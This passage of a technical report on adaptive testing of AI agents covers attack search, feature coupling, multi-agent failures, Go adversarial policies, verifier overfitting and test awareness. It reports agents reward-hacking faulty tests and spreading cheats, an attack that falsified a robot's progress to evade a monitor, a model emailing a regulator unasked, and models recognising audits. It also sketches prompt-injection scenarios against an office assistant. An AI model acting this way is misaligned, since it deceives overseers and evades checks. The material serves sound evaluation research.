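| Random | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| Failure-maximising | 55.0% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| Q-DEG | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

The original model ranks first on the standard tasks and last on the Q-DEG scenes, a weakness that the standard tasks alone would not have revealed. But Zhao and colleagues chose the Q-DEG scenes because the original model sometimes failed in them, which put it at a disadvantage. A tester can reverse almost any ranking by choosing scenarios on which the leading agent fails. Chance can also reverse a ranking, since two equally good agents will swap places in about half of repeat tests.

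Testers can make diversity scores harder to inflate by using a measure that the search didn't optimise. Q-DEG spreads out its scenes according to the robot model's internal activity, but Zhao and colleagues measured the scenes' variety with a separate image model.

### Breadth against depth

A tester with a fixed number of runs has to choose between trying more scenarios and studying each one more closely. Suppose the tester has 3,200 runs, 1% of the possible messages to the office assistant exploit a weakness, and each of those messages works 25% of the time.

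| Messages | Runs per message | Expected number of weak messages tried | Expected number that succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 800 | 4 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Running each message once finds the most weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often each message works. Running each of 32 messages 100 times estimates their success rates with a standard error of about four percentage points, but all 32 will probably be harmless.

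Sampling widely at random works badly when most possible scenarios are useless. Zhao and colleagues gave every method 3,200 runs, four on each of 800 scenes. Sampling uniformly from the whole permitted range produced varied scenes, but the robots failed nearly all of them every time. Only 0, 29 and 179 scenes, for the three robot models, were usable, meaning that they led to both successes and failures. Sampling close to the standard scenes caused few failures in the two stronger models. A search that only maximised failures found hundreds of usable scenes, but they clustered around a few configurations. Q-DEG found more varied scenes for all three models, and for π0.5 it also found more usable ones than the failure-maximising search.

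*FATE-VLA* (2026) tests robots on varied scenarios and uses a model to predict which ones will cause failures. It found more failures, and more varied ones, than random search or a search for diversity alone.

Searching longer for strong attacks tends to reduce their variety. Shelar and Desell ran searches of 2,000 evaluations each and found that the 50 strongest prompts became more alike over time under every method they tried. Keeping more groups of prompts didn't reliably prevent this. The method with the fewest groups, typically two, tied for the highest median attack score, but many of its best prompts were variants of a few starting prompts.

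The size of the grid also affects the balance. Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 steps gave each of its 100 cells about 20 attempts. Q-DEG had 10,000 cells and 800 scenes, so it could fill at most 8% of its cells. With so many empty cells, a new scene rarely has to beat an old one, and the search mostly rewards novelty. A coarse grid creates more competition within each cell but can discard a second weakness that falls in the same cell as the first.

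For the office assistant, the tester could divide the 3,200 runs into two stages. Trying 2,000 varied messages once each should produce about five successful attacks. The remaining 1,200 runs allow 240 for each successful attack. The tester could use 120 of these to repeat the message unchanged and measure how often it works, then use the other 120 to change one feature at a time, such as the order number or the claimed sender, to find out what the attack depends on and whether the five attacks share a cause.

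## Coupling between agents, tasks and stages

A tester who changes one feature of a harmless message at a time can miss a weakness that appears only when two features are combined. Suppose the office assistant resists most messages from a colleague's hijacked account and most messages that quote a real order number, but usually gives in when a message has both features. The two features are coupled, which means the effect of one depends on the other.

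Coupling can occur in three places:

- Between features of one task, like the hijacked account and the order number.
- Between agents acting together. An assistant that would refuse to send an invoice may send it because another agent has approved the request.
- Between early and late stages. The assistant may save an attacker's bank details in its notes on Monday and use them for a payment on Friday.

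This is only a working definition, because researchers use the word "coupling" differently and many describe the same thing without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

### Measuring coupling

To measure the coupling between features X and Y, a tester runs the assistant with neither, with X alone, with Y alone and with both. Suppose it never fails with neither feature and fails 10% of the time with either one alone. If the features act independently, it should pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time with both, and fail 19%. If it actually fails 60% of the time, the extra 41 percentage points come from the combination.

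Real agents also fail sometimes with neither feature. If s₀, s_X, s_Y and s_XY are the success rates in the four conditions, then

coupling = (s_X × s_Y / s₀) − s_XY.

The result can be negative. A real order number might make a message more suspicious if the hijacked colleague never handles orders.

With 100 runs per condition, the estimate of 41 points has a margin of error of about 12 points. Weak coupling is much harder to detect. The tester needs about 525 runs per condition to distinguish a coupling of 5 points from zero.

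The answer also depends on how the tester assumes independent features combine. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time with neither feature, 10% with either one alone, and 60% with both. The formula above predicts 18% with both, which leaves 42 percentage points of coupling. The logistic model predicts 55% if each feature adds a fixed amount to the scenario's difficulty, which leaves 5 points. Testers should therefore publish all four failure rates.

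### Coupling, length and difficulty

Coupling is present only when testing the parts separately gives the wrong prediction for the whole. A long task can have no coupling. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of failing at each of ten steps, it fails the whole task about 40% of the time, as tests of the single steps would predict. A very hard task can also have no coupling if its difficulty comes from one feature.

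Random scenarios don't reliably reveal a failure that occurs only when two features appear together. If each feature appears independently in 5% of scenarios, both appear in only one in 400. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a similar problem with permissions. An agent may have good reasons to read files and to send messages, but it can leak a file by doing both.

In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained a small code model to build and repair web pages. For one kind of repair task, a program plants defects such as low contrast or uneven spacing, and it can vary the number of defects, their subtlety and their coupling separately.

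Repairing one flaw can also introduce another. For example, making every gap on a page the same size makes the spacing more consistent but hides which items belong together. The model therefore received no reward if its repair worsened any other approved measure of the page.

These settings don't yet show how much coupling matters. Choubey and colleagues ran the untrained model on many combinations of defects and sorted the combinations into difficulty levels by pass rate, so two tasks at the same level may be hard for different reasons. To isolate the effect of coupling, a tester would keep the number and subtlety of the defects fixed. The trained model lost requirements twice as often when they had to survive an edit as when they were explicit, which may indicate coupling between stages.

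### MAESTRO

An adversary's strength can depend on its surroundings. In a game of laser tag, an opponent that attacks head-on may be most dangerous in an open arena, and a defensive one in winding corridors. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, introduced a training method that chooses the environment and the opponent together. They explained why with an invented table of the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable result:

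| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

Environment 3 and opponent C have the highest averages, so a method that chooses the environment and opponent separately picks that pair, which has a regret of 0.4. Regret is highest, at 0.6, for environment 1 with opponent A, even though both are tied for the lowest average.

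MAESTRO keeps frozen earlier versions of the agent as opponents. Each opponent has its own list of environments in which the agent had high regret against it. MAESTRO usually picks the opponent whose list contains the highest regret. Half the time it then replays an environment from that list, and otherwise it generates and scores a new one. The opponents have to be frozen because a regret score recorded against an opponent that is still learning soon goes out of date.

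In laser tag and car racing, Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six methods that chose environments and opponents separately. On 13 laser-tag levels and 21 racetracks that no agent had trained on, MAESTRO's agents had the best average results against the other methods' agents. Versions of MAESTRO that picked opponents at random or by win rate did worse, so choosing environments and opponents jointly seems to explain part of the gain.

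The researchers also tabulated a trained agent's regret in 16 random environments against every stored opponent. As in the invented table, the highest regret did not occur in the pairing of the environment and opponent with the highest average regret. This is weaker evidence, because noisy estimates can produce the same pattern without any coupling. The games were also small and the results are from 2023, but testers can still keep a separate cross-play matrix for each environment instead of averaging over environments.

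### Groups of agents

A group can do badly even when each member's choices look reasonable. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each requested one of two services or waited. A group completed all eight possible jobs if at least six agents requested service A and at least two requested service B. The group should complete about 7.4 jobs on average if each agent independently picks A 70% of the time and B otherwise, but 4.8 if all nine copy a single choice made with the same odds.

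Such an effect appeared in the experiment with two models. Agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether group members received the same number or different ones, but the groups' results differed markedly between the two cases. Testing agents one at a time would therefore have shown almost no difference.

Results also depend on the mix of participants. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that journeys averaged about 96 minutes when every driver was an AI agent, and 61 to 71 minutes when some drivers were people.

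In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

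Vaid also planted cheats in the record, which rules out the explanation that cheating teams had harder problems. When agents could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection to the model used in most of the experiments. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

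In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, compared with 2% of the others. No agent cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends on the task as well as the model.

Vaid also found coupling between stages. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%.

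**Responsibility that nobody takes**

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model, running each set-up about 30 times. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

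With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. On a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, the model's gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five models. Even a team test can therefore be a poor guide to how the same team will do on another task. The sepsis result also doesn't measure skill, since a program that treated everybody would catch every case.

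Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own parts, and often nobody ran the whole program on real data. Three behaviours (testing the full program, noticing harm and trying to fix it) statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap across models. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have inflated that figure. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help.

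**Agents with different users.** *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either each user had a separate agent, or a single coordinator served everyone. When the users shared a computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value and coordinators achieved 64%, even though the agents in a team could message each other.

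The clinic scenarios make it possible to calculate coupling, because they varied two things. A team or a coordinator handled the calls, and the facts about an urgent patient arrived either in one call or scattered over several. Success meant booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking whoever lost an appointment. The last two columns apply the formula above to the published success rates:

| Model | Coordinator, one call | Coordinator, scattered | Team, one call | Team, scattered | Predicted for team, scattered | Coupling (points) |
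|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 56.9% | 88.8% | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 70.2% | 89.6% | 44.9% | 70.0% | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 59.6% | 85.2% | 44.8% | 57.2% | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 84.6% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 72.2% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 76.3% | 82.5% | 67.9% | 68.3% | 0.4 |

For GPT-5.6-sol, either splitting the work among agents or scattering the facts alone lowered performance by only about four points, but doing both lowered it by 40. The logistic model would still leave 27 points unexplained. Opus 5 teams did 12 to 14 points worse than coordinators whether or not the facts were scattered, so scattering hardly affected their problem with teamwork. The comparison is not exact, because the one-call and scattered scenarios were separate sets built around the same 12 medical situations.

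More communication didn't always help. Opus 5 teams did better in the clinic when their agents could not message each other (81.0% success, compared with 69.5% when they could), perhaps because all the agents could still read shared patient notes.

### Teams of attackers and defenders

None of these group experiments set the agents against an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (updated 2026) observe that most security benchmarks test one agent, treat the defence as a set of fixed rules and record only whether the attack succeeded. They call for tests in which a team of attackers and a team of defenders co-evolve. Each agent would have its own role, see only part of the situation and have limited communication, so that a team couldn't win through one very capable member. The tests would run long enough for early actions to have delayed consequences, and scores would cover coordination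 and safe behaviour as well as the outcome.

For the office assistant, one attacker might pose as a supplier with new bank details while another, using a colleague's account, confirms them. The defenders might be the assistant and a separate agent that approves payments. The proposal is reasonable because agents behave so differently in groups, but it is an untested research agenda. Like any co-evolving pair, such teams could also cycle through strategies or forget them, and the tester would have to check more agents to find the cause.

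### The cost of testing combinations

Ten features that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. Measuring only the 45 pairs takes 56 conditions (one with no features, ten with one and 45 with two), or 5,600 runs at 100 runs per condition. Searching for coupled failures takes fewer runs than measuring them. Six well-chosen scenarios can include every on-off combination of every pair, but they may miss a failure that needs three features, and running each scenario once may miss a failure that happens only sometimes.

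Testing groups of agents multiplies the computation needed again. Paliskara and colleagues report that one pass through 74 of their scenarios with an Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Twenty passes, their usual number, would process about 68 billion.

Causes also become hard to assign. In the example with a 60% failure rate, removing either the hijacked account or the order number alone lowers the rate to 10%. Each feature therefore appears to be responsible for 50 percentage points, and together they add up to 100, which is more than the 60 points there are to explain.

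The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added, and here it gives each feature 30 points. An exact calculation for nine agents needs results for all 512 subsets of the team. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that such methods assume cooperating agents with known goals, but an attacker can hide its contribution, and the fault may lie in the environment rather than in any agent.

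When a failure depends on a combination of features, an adaptive evaluator that attributes it to only one will vary that feature next and may no longer reproduce the failure. The evaluator should store the whole combination as the starting point for new scenarios, along with the success rates for each feature alone.

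## Overfitting to the evaluator

An evaluator that stores every attack that has worked on the office assistant will soon have hundreds. If the developer trains the assistant on them, its score will go up, but it may have learned to resist only those attacks. Long contact between an agent and its evaluator can make a score misleading in three ways:

- The agent becomes fitted to a known adversary or verifier. The assistant resists every stored attack but still falls for new ones.
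- The evaluator becomes fitted to one agent. It collects mailboxes on which this assistant failed, and some of those failures were bad luck.
- The agent recognises the test. The assistant takes more care than usual because the mailbox looks artificial.

An agent overfitted to its evaluator looks safer than it is, and an agent that recognises tests probably does too. If the evaluator has collected failures that happened by chance, the agent looks worse than it is.

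### Go programs with a simple weakness

The best evidence about fitted agents comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could see the KataGo network's output for any position, but not the network's weights. An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers used a curriculum. The adversary started against an early version of KataGo and faced a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a set level.

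The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and repeated the attack.

The new adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo took 4,096 search steps before each move. With that much search, KataGo is much stronger than any human player. Yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Testing KataGo only against strong players would probably never have revealed either weakness.

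### What retraining fixed

KataGo's developer started adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the results along with two defences of its own. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which mostly detects local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

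Retraining worked against the attacks that the programs had trained on. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original ring adversary, and the nine-round program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the defended programs:

| Defended program | New adversary | Program's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
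|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round program | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round program | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round program | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adjusted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

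In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. By May 2024, KataGo had also trained on positions from the first two attacks in the table, but an attack with a larger ring still beat it in most games.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply. But the new adversaries took far less computation than the programs they beat, with the gift attack using 6% as much as its target and the separately trained ring attack less than 5%. Repairing a known weakness takes even less computation. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

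Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to counter, but the programs had to learn them more or less one at a time.

Later work has not settled whether a Go program can withstand a new adversary. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and cut the ring adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this against the original adversary, in 720 games starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, and didn't train a new adversary. KataGo had already cut the original adversary's win rate to zero, and new adversaries then beat KataGo. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes training on blind spots that was still going on in 2025.

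### New opponents in other games

A defence that has faced only old attackers can look much better than it is. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), language models wrote programs to extract a password from another model. They then wrote defences, and within ten rounds none of the attackers tested could get the password. The paper suggests that defence is easier than attack in this puzzle, but all of those attackers were written before the new defences. The retrained KataGo looked equally safe until somebody trained a new adversary against it.

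Head-to-head results don't predict how an agent will do against a new opponent either. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports on card-game agents that were closely matched against each other but 28 percentage points apart when each faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The study trained one such opponent per agent, so part of the gap could be chance. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), newly trained opponents beat a self-play Street Fighter agent 96% or 91% of the time, depending on which side the agent played.

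An attacker can also become fitted to a defence. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), language-model agents wrote attacks on a simulated humanoid robot and defences against them. Of 40 undefended missions under attack, 30 failed. With a defence running, the robot completed only 11 of 90 missions under the attacks that had caused those failures. Some later attacks avoided detection by staying just within the defence's limits. One falsified the robot's reported progress but raised it slowly enough to pass a speed check.

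### Fitting the verifier

An agent that can keep trying until a verifier accepts its work will tend to find the verifier's mistakes. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, built artificial verifiers that reject 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of incorrect programs. Suppose an agent writes a correct program 10% of the time and resubmits until the strictest of these accepts one. If the verifier accepts every correct program, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

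0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 31%.

The agent eventually passes every task, but more than two-thirds of its accepted programs are wrong. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat or knowing how the verifier works. Training that rewards accepted programs would have a similar effect, because it would reinforce any kind of wrong program the verifier accepts.

### Failures selected by chance

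A search for an agent's weaknesses also picks up its bad luck, which is why Rutherford and colleagues reran their agents on the worst levels and reported only the new results. Suppose a tester runs the office assistant five times on each of 200 mailboxes and keeps those on which it fails at least three times. The true failure rate is 10% on every mailbox, so none is harder than the others. The chance of at least three failures in five runs is

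10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

Across 200 mailboxes, the tester should therefore expect 200 × 0.0086, or about 1.7, to show at least three failures by chance. There is an 82% chance of finding at least one such mailbox. On average, the selected mailboxes will appear to have a failure rate of 61%.

An adaptive evaluator can compound these mistakes. If it tests 200 new mailboxes in each of ten rounds, it will collect about 17 that only look hard. If it also uses them as templates for new mailboxes, it will copy details that had nothing to do with the failures.

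New runs can separate the unlucky mailboxes from the hard ones. Suppose that ten of the 200 mailboxes have a 50% failure rate. The first five runs should select about five of these, along with 1.6 of the ordinary ones. If the tester then runs each selected mailbox 20 more times and keeps those with at least six new failures, each selected hard mailbox has a 98% chance of being kept, and each ordinary one has a 1% chance. This doesn't recover the other five hard mailboxes, which by chance produced too few failures in the first runs to be selected.

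Skipping the new runs can also make equal agents look different. If a second assistant with the same 10% failure rate is tested on the selected mailboxes, it will fail about 10% of the time and look far better than the first assistant, whose original failure rate on them was 61%.

Rerunning a scenario corrects for luck, but the scenario can still be hard for one agent and easy for the rest. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against other models, most of the attacks failed. A scenario that is hard for only one agent is useful for repairing that agent, but it belongs in a comparison only if the tester searched for weaknesses in all the agents equally.

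### How feedback uses up a held-out set

Developers often test the finished agent on held-out scenarios, which they never use for training. The first test gives an unbiased estimate of the agent's performance. If developers then change the agent because of its score and test it again on the same scenarios, the second estimate may be biased because the new version depends partly on them.

Scores alone can reveal a lot about the answers to a held-out test. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 54% by luck. The developer can then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 100 sets. The vote should score about 60% on the held-out questions, but it will do no better than chance on new ones.

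According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions an analyst can safely answer with n held-out samples grows exponentially with n if the analyst fixes all the questions beforehand. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the analyst takes no precautions, the number grows only in proportion to n.

One precaution is the reusable holdout, which supports a number of queries proportional to n², where n is the number of held-out scenarios. The developer can use the practice scenarios freely, but only the evaluator's software can access the held-out ones. The software compares the agent's scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ clearly, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise, which it can do only a limited number of times. KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid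 Overfitting* (2015) explains that the noise keeps the analyst from fitting the held-out data.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of five points and a best score of 70, a version that scores 73 still appears as 70, while one that scores 76 appears as 75. The developer therefore doesn't see small changes in score, which are the most likely to be due to luck.

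With k submissions and n test scenarios, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √k. The Ladder's guarantee is loose for small tests. With 100 submissions and 1,000 scenarios, the expression is about 0.17, or 17 percentage points, before any constant factor. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. In experiments, the original Ladder was only slightly biased under a deliberate attack that quickly made an ordinary leaderboard inaccurate. On real competition submissions, the two leaderboards barely differed, because the competitors had overfitted little.

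Both methods assume that the held-out scenarios are independent random draws from the situations that matter, and that the developer learns about them only through the protected scores. The simpler version of the Ladder also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. An adaptive evaluator breaks the first assumption if it chooses held-out scenarios based on how agents performed on them. The tester should draw the held-out set at random before the search begins and keep its results from both the generator and the developer. The Ladder tracks only each developer's best score, so it can't show that the latest update made an assistant worse.

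### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave well in a test because it has noticed that it is being tested. Counting how often it writes that it is being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it notices, since it can notice without writing anything. Researchers also show the model an audit transcript next to one from real use and ask which is more realistic. If the model can't tell them apart, it will pick the audit transcript half the time.

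*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) tests two ways of making Petri's simulated audits more realistic. In the first, critique refinement, the auditor writes four possible next actions at each turn. A copy of the model under test criticises each action and the auditor revises it, for two rounds. Copies of the tested model then choose the most realistic version in a knockout contest. The second method, DISH, runs the tested model inside real software for coding agents, such as Claude Code.

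Ahlqvist and colleagues tested refinement on 149 audit instructions, and DISH on 12 coding instructions plus a reworded version of each. The table shows how often the audit transcript won the comparison:

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | With refinement | Ordinary coding audit | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
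| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In the coding audits, using both methods together worked better than using either alone. With refinement alone, every model still picked the real transcript at least 74% of the time.

The refined audits may be fitted to their judge, because copies of the tested model both guided the revisions and judged the final transcripts. That is reasonable if the aim is to convince that model, but another judge might see a smaller improvement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took no part in the refinement, provide some independent support. They found fewer signs in the refined audits that the tested models suspected a test, although GPT-5.5 had shown very few to begin with.

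Scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Refinement also changed what happened in the audits, so these shifts don't show that the models behaved differently because they no longer recognised the test. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, after it found wrongdoing and couldn't reach a responsible person. The refined audits didn't create that situation. They were subtler and more gradual, and in them Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests within routine work.

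Ahlqvist and colleagues ran unrefined audits that used a similar amount of computing power to the refined ones but had 235 auditor turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. The worst branch of each audit showed more worrying behaviour than a refined audit but was much less realistic. Longer audits are therefore better for finding failures, and refined ones are better for judging whether good behaviour would continue in real use.

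In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026), Lim and Neo instead started from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session at a natural point and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. The auditor steered the session towards one of three situations: the user asked only questions, a colleague's login details lay in a nearby file, or a file that the agent needed to change was locked. Three models each faced all three situations in every session, which gave 900 audits.

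A judge compared 90 of these audits, and the ten real sessions they came from, with other real sessions. The audits won 42% of the comparisons and their source sessions won 43%. Audits that Petri built from scratch for the same situations won 29%. The model's output raised the possibility of a test in five of the 900 audits and one of the 100 real sessions. Kimi K3's output, for example, described a locked file as a possible "test/sandbox mechanism".

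Those results are encouraging, but the judge read the real opening as well as the invented ending. The choice of session accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' realism, so the last few exchanges may have had little effect on the judge's decisions. Having the judge compare only the endings would be a harder test. The method also needs real sessions, which a tester may not have for a new kind of agent. For the office assistant, the tester would start from a real employee's mailbox, with permission, and add the attacker's message at the end.

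### The auditor's context

Measured behaviour can change even when the agent under test doesn't. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) varied only the background material given to Petri's auditor. The auditor received either no extra material, a real codebase, or records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark. Slater and colleagues used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and tested two models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran nearly every combination 20 times and had three other models score the results from 1 to 10.

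The largest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. When Grok was the auditor, giving it the codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one tested model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, scores were close to the minimum with or without the codebase. The benchmark records raised the score for all four pairs of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

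The auditor learned little from the records themselves. They came with the benchmark's abstract, and giving the auditor only the abstract produced most of the rise in the score. The abstract probably gave the auditor ideas for setting up a situation that invites cheating. When Slater and colleagues described the same behaviour differently, the records no longer raised the score, while a set of codebases still lowered it for three of the four pairs. Neither the records nor the codebases consistently affected flattery or compliance with harmful requests.

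This is a particular problem for adaptive evaluations, because they give the generator new background material after every round. If an office assistant leaks more invoices in round five than in round one, the assistant may have become weaker, or the attacker may have been given a more useful description. The tester can distinguish these by rerunning the first round's assistant with the fifth round's attacker and material.

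### Safeguards

The strongest check on a fitted agent is an adversary from a family its developer has never seen, preferably one trained against the finished agent. But if that adversary fails, it may simply be weak. The separately trained ring attack won only 4% of its games when the nine-round Go program used 4,096 search steps per move, yet another adversary won 42% when the program used 65,536. A tester who had tried only the first might have called the program nearly safe. The tester also has to decide what counts as a new family. The ring attacks looked much alike to people but were different enough to beat programs trained on earlier ones.

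Having separate developers build the training scenarios and the test scenarios keeps an agent from benefiting from quirks in shared code. The two teams can still have the same blind spots, especially if their generators use the same language model. Weaknesses can also persist when a different team trains an agent with a different design. Tseng and colleagues trained their vision transformer entirely on its own games, and the original ring adversary, with no adjustment, still won 2.5% of its games against it. The separation also ends when the testers publish their attacks, because the developer can then train on them.

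Hiding the verifier stops an agent from reading the verifier's code and writing an answer to fit it, but every published score still reveals something about the verifier. An assistant in training could learn from pass-or-fail results alone that the verifier checks only outgoing mail, and start putting invoices in a shared folder that the attacker can open. Secrecy also makes such gaps harder for outsiders to find.

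Repeated trials reduce the effect of luck but don't correct other errors. If the verifier misses shared folders, it will miss them in all 1,000 runs, and an assistant that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again. In Slater and colleagues' study, 20 runs per setting were enough to show that a codebase greatly lowered the reward-hacking score. More runs would make both averages more precise but wouldn't show which is closer to the model's behaviour in real use.

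## Keeping scores comparable when the test changes

Suppose the office assistant scored 60% in spring, and an updated version scores 50% in autumn on a test that has changed in between. The new mailboxes may be harder, the update may have made the assistant worse, or a new verifier may be rejecting good work. Three extra measurements help to tell these apart. If only one thing changed and the autumn verifier does all the scoring, the results should look like this:

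| Cause | Spring assistant on autumn mailboxes | Autumn assistant on spring mailboxes | Autumn verifier on stored runs that people have judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mailboxes | 50% | 60% | Agrees with people |
| Worse assistant | 60% | 50% | Agrees with people |
| Faulty verifier | 50% | 50% | Rejects some good runs |

In practice, several things change at once, sometimes without announcement. Artificial Analysis publishes an index that combines many AI benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports three named versions of the index since 2024, and at least five more changes of scale under an unchanged name. After these changes, the median ratio of new to old scores for the same models was between 0.56 and 0.88, so a model's score of 60 could become anything from 34 to 53.

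### Anchor sets and linking

An anchor set is a group of scenarios used unchanged in every round. It lets a tester convert scores from one round to the scale of another, which psychologists call linking. Suppose the spring and autumn tests share three anchor mailboxes. The tester fits a Rasch model to each test separately, setting the average difficulty of each test to zero on its own scale.

| Anchor mailbox | Difficulty on the spring scale | Difficulty on the autumn scale | Difference |
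|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

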